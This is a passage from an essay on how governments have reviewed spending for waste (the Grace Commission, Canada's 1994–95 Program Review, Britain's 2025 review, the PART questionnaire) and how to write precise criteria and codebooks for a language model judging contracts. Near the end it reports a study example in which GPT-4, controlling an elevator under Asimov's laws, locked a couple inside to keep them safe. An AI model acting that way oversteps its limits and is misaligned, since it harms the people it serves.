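| Management improvements | 32 | 73.4 | 21.5 |
| All sets CBO could estimate | 67 | 298.4 | 97.9 |
| Too vague, or too little data | 23 | 80.7 | none |

CBO therefore found about a third of the savings the commission claimed for the same proposals. The two estimates aren't fully comparable. CBO estimated the effect on the deficit in fiscal years 1985 to 1987, while the commission estimated savings over the first three years of full operation, whenever those came, and assumed inflation of 10 percent, about twice CBO's rate. For cuts to federal pensions, the commission used payroll costs projected for 2001 to 2003 and discounted them to 1983 values. Grace told the Senate that the $424 billion didn't refer to the next three years. That is a fair defense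 of the arithmetic, but a reader worried about the deficit in 1984 was unlikely to learn this from the headline figure.

CBO's own total also depends on what counts as a saving. Almost a quarter of it, $23.2 billion, came from replacing some direct government loans to farmers, rural households and small businesses with guarantees of private loans. The government recorded a direct loan as spending but recorded a guarantee only if the borrower defaulted. Much of this "saving" would therefore have come from no longer recording lending as spending, though some borrowers would also have lost their loans.

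Policy changes made up 172 of the 396 recommendations, or 43 percent, but 60 percent of the savings the commission claimed for all 396. All of the policy changes needed an act of Congress, as did about half of the savings from better management. The administration could therefore have achieved roughly a fifth of the reviewed savings through better management under existing law. The Congressional Budget Office and General Accounting Office (GAO) judged the projected savings from policy changes "much too large to be attributed simply to eliminating waste and inefficiency." GAO objected to the label itself in its testimony the day the analysis came out, *The Grace Commission's Major Proposals To Control Federal Costs* (1984), because much of the commission's work concerned policy and legislation.

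Several of the commission's largest proposals depended on unstated assumptions about what the spending was for. The commission wanted to tax federal benefits, which it claimed would yield $58.9 billion, partly because many benefits went to people above the poverty line and so did little to reduce poverty. GAO replied that Congress had designed these programs to help people with specific problems, not to close the poverty gap. Food aid to a family just above the poverty line is badly aimed if its purpose is to reduce poverty, but it may not be if its purpose is to make sure people can eat.

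The commission also proposed selling the federal agencies that market electricity from public dams. GAO pointed out that the commission had considered only electricity, though the dams also serve irrigation, navigation, flood control and wildlife. The commission also proposed limiting the growth of health care spending to the growth rate of the economy, without specifying which services patients would keep. CBO and GAO thought savings on that scale would also require lower benefits, tighter eligibility or higher charges to patients.

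The commission found some things worth fixing. GAO saw some merit in 242 of the 396 recommendations, although it had already made similar ones in 150 of those cases. Many of the proposals it found without merit were among those with the largest claimed savings. CBO expected $3.7 billion from a proposal to hire more staff to collect unpaid taxes and examine returns, and to change how tax disputes were handled. This was well below the $10.7 billion the commission claimed, but it was a real gain in efficiency, and it came from spending more on administration.

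### Canada's Program Review, 1994 to 1995

Ten years later, Canada's government put explicit questions to nearly every federal program. Its review covered about C$52 billion of spending and left out only the major programs whose payments are fixed by statute. The Canada School of Public Service's *Canada's Federal Spending Reviews*, a history by the government's own training college, lists six tests. In shorter words, they were:

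1. Does the program still serve a public interest?
2. Does government need to be involved at all?
3. Is this a job for the federal government or for the provinces?
4. Could a business or a voluntary group take over some or all of it?
5. If the program stays, how could it run more efficiently?
6. Can the country afford everything that is left, and if not, what should go?

Officials consider efficiency only in the fifth question, after they have argued for the program's existence. People reviewing programs for waste tend to start with efficiency, or else ask the first four questions but label them efficiency, as the Grace Commission did. Unlike the others, the sixth question can't be answered for one program at a time, because a program that passes the first five can still lose its funding to a better use of the money.

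Departments had about three months in the summer of 1994 to answer. A committee of senior civil servants, a committee of ministers, and the full cabinet then challenged their plans in turn. Under the cuts announced in the February 1995 budget, spending under review was to fall by 18.9 percent in three years. The transport department lost 51 percent of its budget and the health department 4 percent, while the department responsible for Indigenous peoples gained 12 percent. Public service employment fell by about 45,000, including 8,000 jobs that moved to other employers. The federal deficit was gone by 1997–98.

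The questions may not explain all of the cuts, because the government was also under severe financial strain. At least part of the pressure to cut therefore had nothing to do with the merits of any program. Interest on the debt took almost 34 cents of every dollar of federal revenue, up from 11 cents in the mid-1970s, according to *The Canadian Experience in Reducing Budget Deficits and Debt* (1996). In October 1994, while the committees were still reviewing departments' plans, higher interest rates forced the government to look for deeper savings to meet its deficit targets, according to the budget (Government of Canada, 1995).

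But pressure alone hadn't worked before. The deficit was about 8 percent of the economy in 1984–85, when a new government set up the Nielsen Task Force to review some 1,000 programs, using teams drawn from business and government. Lindquist and Shepherd (2023), in *Spending reviews and the Government of Canada*, explain that nobody had settled whether the task force was meant to cut spending, improve management or find other ways to deliver services. Its teams lacked the time and information to cost their options fully, and the government's later decisions matched their ideas only loosely. From 1990 the same government tried limiting spending growth. It planned for a 1994–95 deficit of C$10 billion, but the actual deficit was C$37.5 billion (OECD, 1999), partly because of a recession.

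The questions alone didn't produce large cuts either. From 2007, Canadian departments answered similar questions in a four-year cycle that began while the budget was in surplus. Each had to identify the lowest-priority 5 percent of its program spending. According to the Canada School of Public Service, the savings were modest, and the government reinvested most of them.

The effect of political backing is harder to isolate. The Prime Minister chose the ministers who vetted the plans and supported the result, and the finance minister had consulted widely on the deficit beforehand. Speer's *Getting Out of a Fiscal Hole* (2017) includes a first-person recollection that puts winning over colleagues first and the public second. It adds that a currency crisis in Mexico and a warning in the *Wall Street Journal* had helped prepare Canadians. Jocelyne Bourgon, who headed the civil service at the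 time, thought the scale of the cuts made them easier to accept, because people fight hard when only their own program is cut, but the public was judging whether the whole package was fair.

Sources disagree even about what part the questions played. Bourgon wrote that the government set no targets until it had seen departments' proposals. The textbook *Thinking Government*, citing the political scientist Donald Savoie, maintains that the finance department and the ministers' committee simply ordered specified cuts. There have been too few reviews to separate the causes cleanly, but most likely fiscal pressure and cabinet support determined how much Canada cut, while the questions helped decide where to cut and gave ministers reasons they could defend in public.

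Some cuts were mistakes even though the reasons for them were good. The Canada School of Public Service concludes that some departments cut too deeply and later needed new money. It includes defense among them, because the calm that planners expected after the Cold War never came. Lindquist and Shepherd mention gaps in affordable housing. By 1997 Bourgon was warning of a "quiet crisis" in keeping and recruiting civil servants.

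### Britain's line-by-line review of 2025

In December 2024 the British finance minister, Rachel Reeves, announced the country's first zero-based review of spending in 17 years. Departments would examine every line of their day-to-day budgets, and panels of outside experts, including former bank executives, would challenge them. HM Treasury's *Chancellor: Every pound spent will deliver Plan for Change* required spending to contribute to the government's priorities and to be good value for money. Departments were to stop spending that didn't contribute to a priority.

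The priorities came from a published plan that covered economic growth, the health service, safer streets, clean energy and young children's start in life, along with border control and national security. Naming them improved on "nonessential," since an official could at least look up what the government wanted. But "contributing to" growth is nearly as broad a test as relating "at all" to DEI, because almost any public service helps somebody to work. The tests can also conflict, since an inexpensive, well-run archive may be excellent value but serve no listed priority.

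The government did not publish a common method for applying the tests. In January 2025, five weeks after the launch, Darren Jones, the minister running the exercise, told Parliament in a written answer that departments were still working out with the Treasury what their reviews would consist of (Jones, 2025, *Government Departments*). That month he also announced that ministers who failed to find savings of 5 percent would get no money for new projects (City AM, *Spending review*), so officials had a figure for the savings before they had the findings, as at the VA.

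When Jones was asked in June to publish the reviews, he described the savings but didn't mention publication. The government did publish each department's efficiency plan. Together, the plans contain efficiencies worth £13.8 billion a year by 2028–29, about a third of it from automation and online services. The Office for Value for Money (2025), a temporary Treasury unit that worked on the plans, insisted that the exercise "was not about cuts." It counted only "technical efficiencies," which Civil Service World's *Spending Review 2025* describes as more output for the same input, or the same output for less.

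Under that definition, a department can't count closing a service as an efficiency, which avoids the Grace Commission's central confusion. But it also means the published plans contain little about the purpose of the line-by-line review, which was to find things to stop. In *Spending review 2025*, a commentary for the Institute for Government, a research group, Paxton (2025) thought the review had probably made decisions better informed. But Paxton found this hard to see in the published documents, and couldn't tell whether departments had identified any specific program as poor value. The Treasury had named one when it launched the review, a £6.5 million scheme to place social workers in schools. An evaluation had found no evidence that the scheme improved social care outcomes.

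"Every pound" was also an exaggeration. Gemma Tetlow, the institute's chief economist, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the review had not looked seriously at welfare payments (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). She gave housing as an example. If the housing department builds cheap homes, it pays for them while the welfare department saves on rent support, so neither department's own budget shows whether the homes are worth building. The government has since started reviews by theme, such as homelessness, to inform the next round of budgets in 2027.

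### What carries over to a model

Zero-based budgeting failed in Georgia because there was too much to read, which is much less of a problem for a language model. A model could read 11,000 decision packages in full and compare each with the others. But it would still be reading what managers had written to protect their programs, and managers can now use models to write it. Reading more is no substitute for evidence from outside the agency, such as the evaluation of the British social-work scheme.

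The need to state a purpose applies equally to language models. A model given the Grace Commission's material and told that benefits exist to reduce poverty would reasonably flag aid to families above the poverty line. If it is told instead that benefits exist to meet specific needs, it should reach GAO's conclusion. If it is given neither purpose, it has to pick one, and its answer may not include which one it picked.

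CBO and GAO's way of sorting proposals also suits language models. An operator can have a model separate proposals that would deliver the same service for less money from those that would deliver less service or serve fewer people. A proposal's text often contains enough information to do this, and the operator can send the second group to whoever has the authority to change policy. If the Grace Commission had sorted its list this way, it could not have presented most of its savings as the removal of waste.

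A model prompted to judge one contract at a time can't apply Canada's sixth question, or any other test of affordability, because affordability depends on the rest of the budget. It also can't detect overlaps between items. The savings in the Grace Commission's separate reports added up to $545 billion, from which the commission had to subtract $120.6 billion for double counting. An operator with a fixed sum to spend needs a ranking of the whole list and ordinary code to add up the amounts.

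Canada's six questions would make a poor prompt because "public interest" is as vague as "waste," and the government published no definition precise enough for two strangers to apply the same way. Committees of civil servants and ministers decided what the term meant as they argued over particular programs, and departments explained what a cut would do. A model given the questions would rely on its default interpretation instead. It could still help by drafting the case for and against each program before a committee met.

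The questions were only part of why Program Review worked. Ministers could also trade a cut in one region against a cut in another and commit the cabinet to the result. They had to answer for that result later, when the armed forces turned out to need some of the money back.

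## Scoring programs by questionnaire: the Program Assessment Rating Tool

In early 2002, President George W. Bush's budget included effectiveness grades for 130 federal programs. Staff at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had assigned the grades from their own knowledge of the programs. They published no criteria, so an agency had little basis for contesting a bad grade. That spring, OMB wrote the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), a questionnaire of about 25 to 30 questions. By the 2008 budget, examiners had used it on 973 programs, which made up 96 percent of federal spending, according to the Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University.

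PART is the closest human precedent for giving a language model fixed instructions and a long list of programs. Many examiners answered the same questions about very different programs. OMB published their answers and reasons, so outsiders could check whether the examiners had applied the questions consistently.

### From answers to a rating

An OMB examiner and the agency running the program worked out the answers together, and the examiner's superiors settled disagreements. Most questions allowed only "yes" or "no." Questions about results also allowed "large extent" and "small extent," which earned partial credit. A section's score was the percentage of "yes" answers, so four out of five gave 80. Examiners could give some questions more weight, but only before answering them.

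OMB then combined the four section scores. GAO's *Performance Budgeting* (2004), a review of the first 234 assessments, lists the section scores of one program without naming it. Its total works out like this:

| Section | What the questions covered | Weight | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and design | Is the purpose clear, and does the design make sense? | 20% | 80 | 16.0 |
| Strategic planning | Are there sound yearly and long-term goals? | 10% | 100 | 10.0 |
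| Management | Does the agency watch the money and fix problems? | 20% | 46 | 9.2 |
| Results | Does the program meet its goals? | 50% | 39 | 19.5 |
| Total | | 100% | | 54.7 |

A program was "effective" at 85 or above, "moderately effective" from 70 to 84, "adequate" from 50 to 69, and "ineffective" below 50. This one was rated "adequate," which did not show its perfect planning score or its poor results. Most programs had five results questions, so with equal weights each was worth up to 10 points of the total. Changing one of those answers from "yes" to "no" would have lowered the program's score to 44.7 and its rating to "ineffective."

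A fifth rating, "results not demonstrated," overrode the score. OMB used it when it couldn't agree with an agency on how to measure a program or had too little evidence of performance. About half of the first 234 programs received it. Their scores ranged from 83, for the Consumer Product Safety Commission, to 15, for the VA's disability compensation.

GAO advised readers to take the label to mean that a program's effectiveness was unknown, not that the program was ineffective. The VA script of 2025 had no such label, which is partly why it flagged the ceiling lifts. But the Bush administration blurred this distinction by arguing that a program without demonstrated results had no better claim to money than a clearly failing one.

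### Similar programs, different answers

GAO compared the answers for 28 programs in nine groups, such as wildfire control and disability payments. The sample was too small and selective to give an error rate for all 234 programs, but GAO found some clear inconsistencies.

Some of the trouble came from subjective words. For example, a program's goals had to be "ambitious," but a goal that is ambitious for one program may be unrealistic for a similar program with a narrower purpose. GAO warned that such words let an examiner's own view of a program's purpose affect its rating.

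Other questions combined several tests. One asked whether a program had a few specific, ambitious, long-term goals that focused on outcomes and reflected its purpose. The goals also needed time frames. The guidance didn't specify whether a program had to pass every test or only most of them. The Interior Department's water recycling program got a "no" because its goal of 500,000 acre-feet of reclaimed water a year had no time frame. Federal wildfire programs got a "yes" although their goals had no time frames either. GAO found six such inconsistencies among the 28 programs.

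Examiners also disagreed about what counted as an outcome (a benefit to the public) rather than an output (something the agency produces). OMB accepted the speed and accuracy of claims processing as a stand-in for long-term goals when it rated Social Security's disability insurance, but rejected the same measures for the VA's disability compensation. This may help explain the VA program's score of 15.

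Some programs' questionnaires contained inconsistent answers. Examiners judged that 75 programs lacked adequate annual goals, but gave 15 of them credit for progress on those goals, although the guidance required a "no." A few lines of code would have caught this. They also judged that 90 programs lacked regular, independent evaluations of good quality, but credited 29 of them with independent evaluations showing that the programs worked. GAO called this illogical too, though a program with one good evaluation and no plans for another might deserve both answers.

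### How OMB responded

OMB had tried to prevent such problems. It tested a draft on 67 programs and removed the question "Is the federal role critical?" because the answer depended on a person's politics. Its written guidance explained the purpose of each question and the evidence needed for a "yes," and a team of experienced examiners helped colleagues with hard cases. A panel of OMB and agency officials also rechecked 10 percent of the assessments, using the questions staff considered most subjective. The panel could recommend changes but couldn't enforce them.

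After the first round, OMB rewrote several questions. Examiners now had to decide only whether a program's design was free of major flaws, not whether it was "optimally designed." OMB dropped a question about "significant" impact, partly because it worked against small programs. It also split the question about long-term goals into one about whether a program had suitable measures and another about targets and deadlines. The water recycling program could now get credit for its measure and lose credit only for the missing deadline. But the second question, about "ambitious targets and timeframes," still combined two tests and kept the word "ambitious."

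OMB planned to recheck 25 percent of assessments in the second round, this time without agency officials on the panel. GAO worried that leaving them out would hurt the credibility of the checks. GAO finished its review before the second round's results were public, so its counts can't show how much the new wording helped.

### Same evidence, different conclusions

People can disagree about what the same completed assessment means. In *What Do We Talk About When We Talk About Performance*, Moynihan (2006) had graduate students examine PART assessments and judge how programs were performing and what funding they needed. Students looking at the same program came to different conclusions and supported them with logical arguments.

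The test was exploratory, and its participants were students, who had no budget to balance or agency to defend. It is better evidence that reasonable people can disagree in this way than it is of how often budget officials do. Moynihan used it to support what he called dialogue theory, which holds that performance information is ambiguous and can lead to different choices from one decision to the next.

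Some of the ambiguity comes from deciding what a program's performance implies for its budget. Gilmour and Lewis (2006), in *Does Performance Budgeting Work?*, give the example of the Border Patrol. Few people would slash its budget because the agency fails to stop illegal crossings, and some would increase it. If a program seems dispensable, the same failure looks like a reason to cut its budget. Two officials could therefore agree on every answer in the questionnaire and still make opposite recommendations, because they disagree about whether the country can do without the program.

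Demaj's *What Can Performance Information Do to Legislators* describes a later experiment with 57 legislators. Performance data led them to move budgets further from existing levels and may have polarized their positions.

### Did the scores affect budgets?

OMB never promised to tie money to scores by formula, and it made some sensible exceptions. It proposed less money for an "effective" program to secure nuclear materials abroad because the program still had unspent funds, and more for an "ineffective" environmental cleanup program that had a new plan.

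On average, though, programs with higher scores did better in the President's budget proposals. For programs that depend on annual appropriations, GAO found that each extra point in the first year was associated with about half a percentage point more proposed budget growth. But scores explained only about 6 percent of the variation in proposed changes, and GAO found a reliable effect only among the smallest third of programs.

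Even that estimate depends heavily on a few drastic changes. Gilmour and Lewis excluded 29 programs, most of them small, whose budgets would have risen or fallen by more than half. Among the rest, the budget of a program scoring one standard deviation above average would typically have grown 2.7 to 4.0 percentage points more than that of a program scoring one standard deviation below. Two such programs were 33.6 points apart in score, a gap for which GAO's estimate implies a difference in growth of about 18 percentage points.

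Gilmour and Lewis also looked for political influence on the scores. Programs created under Democratic presidents scored about 5.5 points lower than those created under Republicans. They couldn't tell whether this was bias or whether those programs had missions that were harder to measure or achieve. When they used a statistical model that allowed for political influence on the scores, the effect of scores on budgets disappeared. They thought this could mean either that politics explained the original effect or that their measures of politics were too crude.

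Then they split the programs by department. In seven departments and agencies that they classed as traditionally Democratic, such as Labor and the Environmental Protection Agency, a score 10 points higher was associated with about 2 percentage points more budget growth. In the others, higher scores weren't associated with more growth. If that result is right, the administration applied the scores to programs it disliked and mostly ignored them for programs it favored. Better wording of the questions wouldn't have prevented this, because the bias was in how officials used the scores.

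The pattern didn't recur the next year. Gilmour and Lewis (2005), in *Assessing Performance Budgeting at OMB*, found that in the 2005 budget, a score 10 points higher went with 4 to 5 percentage points more growth, and that scores mattered at least as much outside the Democratic departments. They could now also look at changes in a program's score, and a 10-point rise was also followed by 4 to 5 points more growth. A program's political associations hardly change in a year, so they are unlikely to explain this result. This is the best evidence that the assessments themselves had some effect, but it isn't conclusive, because most reassessments happened at a program's own request, and managers who ask for one may also be good at winning money.

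OMB intended results to matter most and made them half of the total score, but the purpose score had a larger effect on proposed funding. Among programs first assessed for the 2005 budget, the purpose score had a large effect and the results score had no detectable one. Each additional "yes" on the five purpose questions was associated with about 12 percentage points more growth in proposed funding. Among programs OMB had first assessed a year earlier, the results score did have an effect, though a slightly smaller one than the purpose score.

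Gilmour and Lewis suspected that OMB relied on the purpose questions because good measures of results were scarce. These questions included whether a program addressed a real need and whether it duplicated other efforts, and they noted that a person's politics could easily affect the answers. The administration's proposals therefore tracked a part of the questionnaire that depended heavily on judgment about what government should do.

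Congress, which decides what programs receive, seems to have given the scores less weight. Wang and Biedermann (2012), in *PART*, analyzed more than 1,000 assessments from 2004 to 2008 and found a positive but not statistically significant effect on appropriations. For some programs, a low score could not limit spending. The VA's disability compensation scored 15, but its budget rose by 16 percent in the 2005 proposal because the law entitles veterans to the payments.

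### The case for the questionnaire

Much of what PART did doesn't show up in budgets. Of the 612 recommendations GAO counted in the first round, 82 percent concerned a program's design, management or measurement, not its funding. In its assessment of foster care, for instance, OMB pointed out that the federal government was paying states in a way that rewarded them for keeping children in care. It recommended letting states choose a different way of financing the program, which is more useful than a rating and probably more useful than a cut.

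OMB also put the questions, answers and supporting worksheets on its website, which GAO called unprecedented. Agencies could appeal an answer in writing, and by the 2008 budget OMB had reassessed 186 programs at their request. GAO could find the inconsistent answers on water and wildfire only because OMB had published its reasons. In 2025, by contrast, the VA's contracting staff often couldn't find out who had made a decision.

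Some programs improved their measures. Agency officials complained to GAO about the workload but acknowledged that some of the new measures focused more on outcomes than the old ones had. A year later, GAO's *Program Evaluation* (2005) concluded that the reviews had made agencies pay more attention to improving their evidence. Nathan (2005) argued for keeping the tool in *“Complexifying” Performance Oversight in America’s Governments*, an address to fellow policy scholars.

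FEDweek's *Program Assessment Rating Tool Recognized for Innovation* reported that the share of programs rated at least "adequate" also rose, from 45 to 70 percent in three years. OMB was adding programs during that time, so the two figures don't cover the same group. Some of the rise may also reflect better paperwork. Jung (2009) found that programs with more ambiguous goals got lower performance ratings. This is partly built in, because the questionnaire rewarded specific goals. An agency could therefore raise its score by writing clearer goals without serving anyone better, though clear goals make it easier to find out whether a program works.

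Lavertu, Lewis and Moynihan (2013), in *Government Reform, Political Ideology, and Administrative Burden*, found that managers in agencies with a liberal reputation reported spending more effort on PART than managers in those with a conservative reputation. Part of the gap reflected a real difference in workload, since OMB had required more of the liberal agencies relative to their capacity, but part seemed to come from the managers' own politics.

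### Why it ended, and what Congress kept

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, ran PART. A 1993 law, the Government Performance and Results Act, already required agencies to set goals and to consult Congress about their strategic plans. OMB sometimes replaced those goals with its own. GAO warned that others were unlikely to use the assessments unless they trusted them and broadly agreed with the goals. House appropriators wanted OMB to involve them at every stage and warned that secrecy about the ratings would make Congress less likely to use them.

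No statute required PART, so the Obama administration could stop using it after taking office in 2009. Jeffrey Zients, the official in charge of government performance, told senators that year that neither Congress nor the agencies were using the information.

Congress put parts of the approach into law. The GPRA Modernization Act of 2010 requires major agencies to choose a few priority goals, review progress every quarter and publish the results. Agencies must also consult Congress about their goals at least every two years, which addresses the complaint that OMB had chosen goals on its own. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 continues PART's demand for evaluations by requiring large agencies to appoint an evaluation officer, list the questions they most need answered and plan studies to answer them. Neither law gives each program an overall score, and the Heritage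 Foundation's *Evidence-Based Fiscal Discipline* has since argued for a "PART 2.0."

### What clearer wording could settle

OMB's revisions worked best, at least on paper, on questions where nobody had much of a stake in the answer. Hardly anyone objects on principle to counting a missing deadline under one question rather than another. Once OMB picked a rule, examiners could follow it and agencies knew how to comply. The same goes for a rule on when claims-processing speed may stand in for a long-term result, provided it is the same for Social Security and the VA. These rules would help a language model as much as an examiner.

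A program for homeless people was harder to judge. Its outreach workers met emergency needs and referred people to other agencies for housing. OMB staff suggested judging it by how many people ended up housed. Agency officials objected that their program paid for only the early stages of help and couldn't be mainly responsible for what came later. If the program reached thousands of people but few of them found homes, it would fail by OMB's measure but might succeed by the agency's. The two sides disagreed about what the program was supposed to achieve, so a longer definition of "outcome" wouldn't settle the dispute.

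Dropping the question about whether the federal role was critical probably made the assessments more uniform. But an examiner who thought the federal government should not be involved in a program could still judge it redundant or its goals too modest. Canada's Program Review had asked a similar question openly and left the answer to ministers.

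## Writing a criterion that a model can apply

An operator can argue about what a program is for before the model runs, or after people start losing contracts. Arguing first takes longer, but it gives the model something to apply. The work goes best in this order:

1. Name the purpose of the spending and who set it.
2. Split the judgment into questions of fact and questions of value.
3. Have someone with the authority to do so settle the questions of value, openly.
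4. Write the codebook, the definitions and examples the model will use.
5. Decide what happens when the file doesn't contain the answer.

Lavingia went almost straight to the fourth step, and Fox skipped that one as well.

### From a broad concept to a score

Political scientists have long had to decide how to apply words like "democracy" to particular countries. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) divides that work into four levels. The right-hand column applies them to a review of VA contracts.

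| Level | What it is | For "nonessential" |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All the meanings people attach to the word | Anything from "can wait a few weeks" to "not worth having" |
| Systematized concept | The one meaning the researcher adopts, spelled out | A service the VA can drop without endangering care, because it can get the same thing another way |
| Indicators | The procedure for scoring a case | Questions to answer from the contract file |
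| Scores | The result for each case | "Keep" or "flag" |

Adcock and Collier consider a measurement valid when its scores capture the systematized concept. They treat disputes about the background concept as important but separate. If a hospital objects to a flag, the operator can ask whether the hospital disputes the label or the definition. Only a dispute over the label calls for better questions or a better model.

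Adcock and Collier also warn against defending a definition as what the word really means, when the honest defense is that it suits the purpose at hand. They caution against stopping at a one-sentence definition without working out what it implies.

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted the four levels for testing AI systems. They complain that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. For instance, two popular tests for stereotyping came with only a general definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide whether a true generalization counted. When nobody writes down a detailed definition separately, few people outside the technical team can find such choices in the instrument. With a written definition, a nurse who can't read Lavingia's code could still tell him whether "direct patient care" should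 include a lift.

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) offers a template for stating the task: measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. Even the routine parts are useful to fill in. For example, an operator has to specify whether the population is contracts or the individual orders placed under them. The VA's own lists of terminations mixed the two.

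### Purpose, facts and values

Most public spending has an official written purpose, usually in a statute. An operator who describes the VA's purpose as "veterans' care" leaves out its work on disability claims. Experts told ProPublica that a model would need information about the agency's essential activities and what supports them to identify nonessential contracts. Lavingia's prompt gave examples of patient care but didn't describe what the hospitals need to provide it.

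Recording who set each purpose also lets the operator rank conflicting purposes. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes two conventions that US courts use for conflicting laws: federal law prevails over state rules, and when a legislature adopts two truly contradictory provisions at the same time, neither takes effect. An operator could tell the model that statutes come before regulations, and regulations before the Secretary's current priorities. At the NEH, recording who set each purpose would have turned up a statute that called for much of what DOGE was about to cancel.

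One way to separate facts from values is to imagine that people have every relevant record. Anything they would still dispute, such as whether the county owes a bus ride to those without cars, is a question of value.

Many questions involve both facts and value judgments. The answer to "Would stopping this service endanger patients?" depends partly on how often the equipment fails, which a maintenance log can show, and partly on how much risk is acceptable, which someone has to decide. The operator can write the acceptable risk into the criterion and leave the model to look for the evidence.

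Someone with authority over the program should then make the value choices and sign them, with reasons, before anyone sees the results. An official who has already seen the totals may be tempted to pick the definition that produces the desired one. The VA, for example, had a target of 10 percent. Publishing the choices lets people object to them directly and lets lawyers check them before they do any damage.

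### Writing the codebook

*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) distinguishes three levels of definition. The simplest is the bare label, as in "Is this a protest?" The next is a dictionary definition. The most specific is a stipulative definition, which an expert writes for one use.

Four codebooks that researchers use for protests differ in what they count as one. One requires at least three participants, another requires "a large number," and a third sets no minimum. One explicitly excludes labor strikes, and another includes them. None of the four is more accurate than the others, because they serve different studies, but a researcher who gives a model only the word "protest" has not specified which definition to apply.

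Human coders used to force that choice by asking whether strikes counted or how many people had to take part, whereas a model can "fail silently," as Halterman and Keith put it. They simulated a study in which peaceful protests had a small positive effect and violent ones a large negative effect, using a codebook that didn't mention violence. The estimates were biased no matter how accurately the simulated model followed the codebook, and greater accuracy only reduced their spread.

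A practical test of whether a codebook is complete is to have two experts apply it separately, with no other guidance, and see whether they agree almost perfectly. The test applies only to tasks where each document has one correct label once the definitions are complete. Judging whether spending is wasteful, in the sense of not being worth the cost, becomes such a task only after somebody has settled the value questions.

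A written codebook can easily omit things its own team knows. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) cites a codebook for sorting politicians' statements about European summits. The original coders, after several rounds of training, reached an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Independent coders who had only the published document reached about 0.43. The original team had presumably settled some hard cases in conversation and never written them down. A language model, like the independent coders, has only the written document to work from.

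*Codebook LLMs* recommends clarifying what belongs in each category and what doesn't, with examples of both. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses rules for "yes," "no" and "tricky" cases. The researchers had GPT-5.5 draft codebooks from published articles, then checked every part against the source article and corrected it. An operator could similarly have a model search a few hundred contracts for tricky cases, which a person would then decide. Halterman and Keith caution that such help might make people too confident that they have covered everything.

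Revisions need the same care as the first draft. Tai and Li fix unclear wording but don't make changes that would add a new substantive test. The VA prompt's "clarifications" of past errors, by contrast, were policy decisions about what to cancel.

He, Nadeem and colleagues tested two remedies for ambiguous rules, using 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations with chatbots. They rewrote the rules to reduce disagreement, and they gave the models instructions for interpreting the rules. Both remedies made the judgments of a panel of models significantly more consistent. But a panel could also agree on a reading that no official would have chosen, so someone still has to approve the rewritten rule.

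### When the file is silent

Tai and Li's other codebook, for political violence in Pakistan, suggests that even "can't tell" needs a definition. Its "Other" category covered events that were "not easily categorized" or didn't fit elsewhere. Llama 3.3 correctly labeled only 42 percent of the reports that belonged there, and labeled another 30 percent of them assassinations. The entry for assassination mentioned bodies found with bullet wounds, so an unexplained killing looked like a match.

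Tai and Li specified that "Other" applies when the report has too little information about the attacker and the target, or when the event fits no other category. In cases where someone finds a body, they limited assassination to those where the report shows that somebody had singled out the victim. On reports set aside for testing, the score for "Other" improved from 0.43 to 0.54, which is still poor on a scale where 1 is perfect.

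A model can also overuse a catch-all category. When applying the European codebook, the model put 70 statements in the neutral category, and 29 of them belonged elsewhere. If "not in the file" is the easy answer, a model may give it without reading closely. The codebook therefore has to specify which documents the model must search and what would count as an answer.

The operator also has to decide who looks up the missing fact and what happens to the contract in the meantime. This is easier to manage if the model must quote the passage it relied on, because a simple script can confirm that the passage appears in the file and a reviewer can read two sentences instead of eighty pages. Someone still has to read the quotation, since it can be genuine and fail to support the answer.

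### How much to settle in advance

All this takes time and isn't always worth it. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyzes the same choice in law. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, is specified before anyone acts. With a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed," a court decides afterwards what counts as reasonable. Rules generally take more work to write, while standards take more work to interpret and apply. The extra work of writing a rule is done once but saves work in every case, so a rule is worth writing when there will be many similar cases.

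Let W be the extra hours needed to write the rule, s the hours needed to decide one case under the standard, and r the hours needed under the rule. The rule saves time overall when the number of cases is greater than

W / (s − r).

Suppose a good definition of "nonessential" takes 600 hours to write and cuts the review time for each contract from 30 minutes to 10. The time saved would equal the time spent writing it after 1,800 contracts. The VA, with 90,000 contracts, would save a net 29,400 hours, but an office with 300 contracts would lose 500. That office should probably have a sensible person read the contracts instead.

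This arithmetic still applies when a language model does the judging. The model can apply a vague standard with almost no effort, but it fills in the standard's meaning from its defaults, which leads to wrong flags that people then spend time checking. If the definition saved 20 minutes per contract, it would save 667 hours on a list of 2,000 flagged contracts, roughly the length of the VA's. Even if people checked only the flagged contracts, the saving would just about make up for the time spent writing the definition, before counting any harm from mistakes.

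Another reason for rules, according to Kaplow, is that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. This benefit mostly comes too late for a review of existing contracts, which the agency has already signed, but it would help the staff who write next year's contracts.

Rules can miss cases they should cover. A rule that protects equipment carrying a patient's weight covers the ceiling lifts but not the oxygen supply. An operator could add more rules, but models tend to follow each instruction less reliably as the list grows. Kaplow treats how detailed a rule should be as a separate choice from whether to decide in advance, and a short rule may be enough. It makes sense to put the time into writing rules for types of contract that appear by the hundred, such as equipment upkeep and software licenses.

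There are good arguments for leaving the rest open. He, Nadeem and colleagues note that broad wording lets lawmakers who disagree pass a statute together, and lets the law adapt to circumstances nobody foresaw. But they argue that the value of broad wording depends on having institutions, such as courts of appeal, to catch bad interpretations. In one of their examples, GPT-4 ran an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown for a deadly virus, GPT-4 shut a couple inside to keep them safe, which was a possible reading of the law that nobody was there to overrule.

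Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, were more optimistic. They predicted that AI would let lawmakers set broad goals and have machines turn them into specific directions, with the benefits of both rules and standards and the drawbacks of neither. That could work for a goal like fewer road deaths, which people can count, but a machine can't measure waste until somebody defines it. An open standard is probably still best for unusual contracts, provided that a person accountable for the result applies it.

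### Four questions in place of "nonessential"

The following criterion is the author's own illustration, and no agency has used it. It replaces "Is this contract nonessential?" with four questions:

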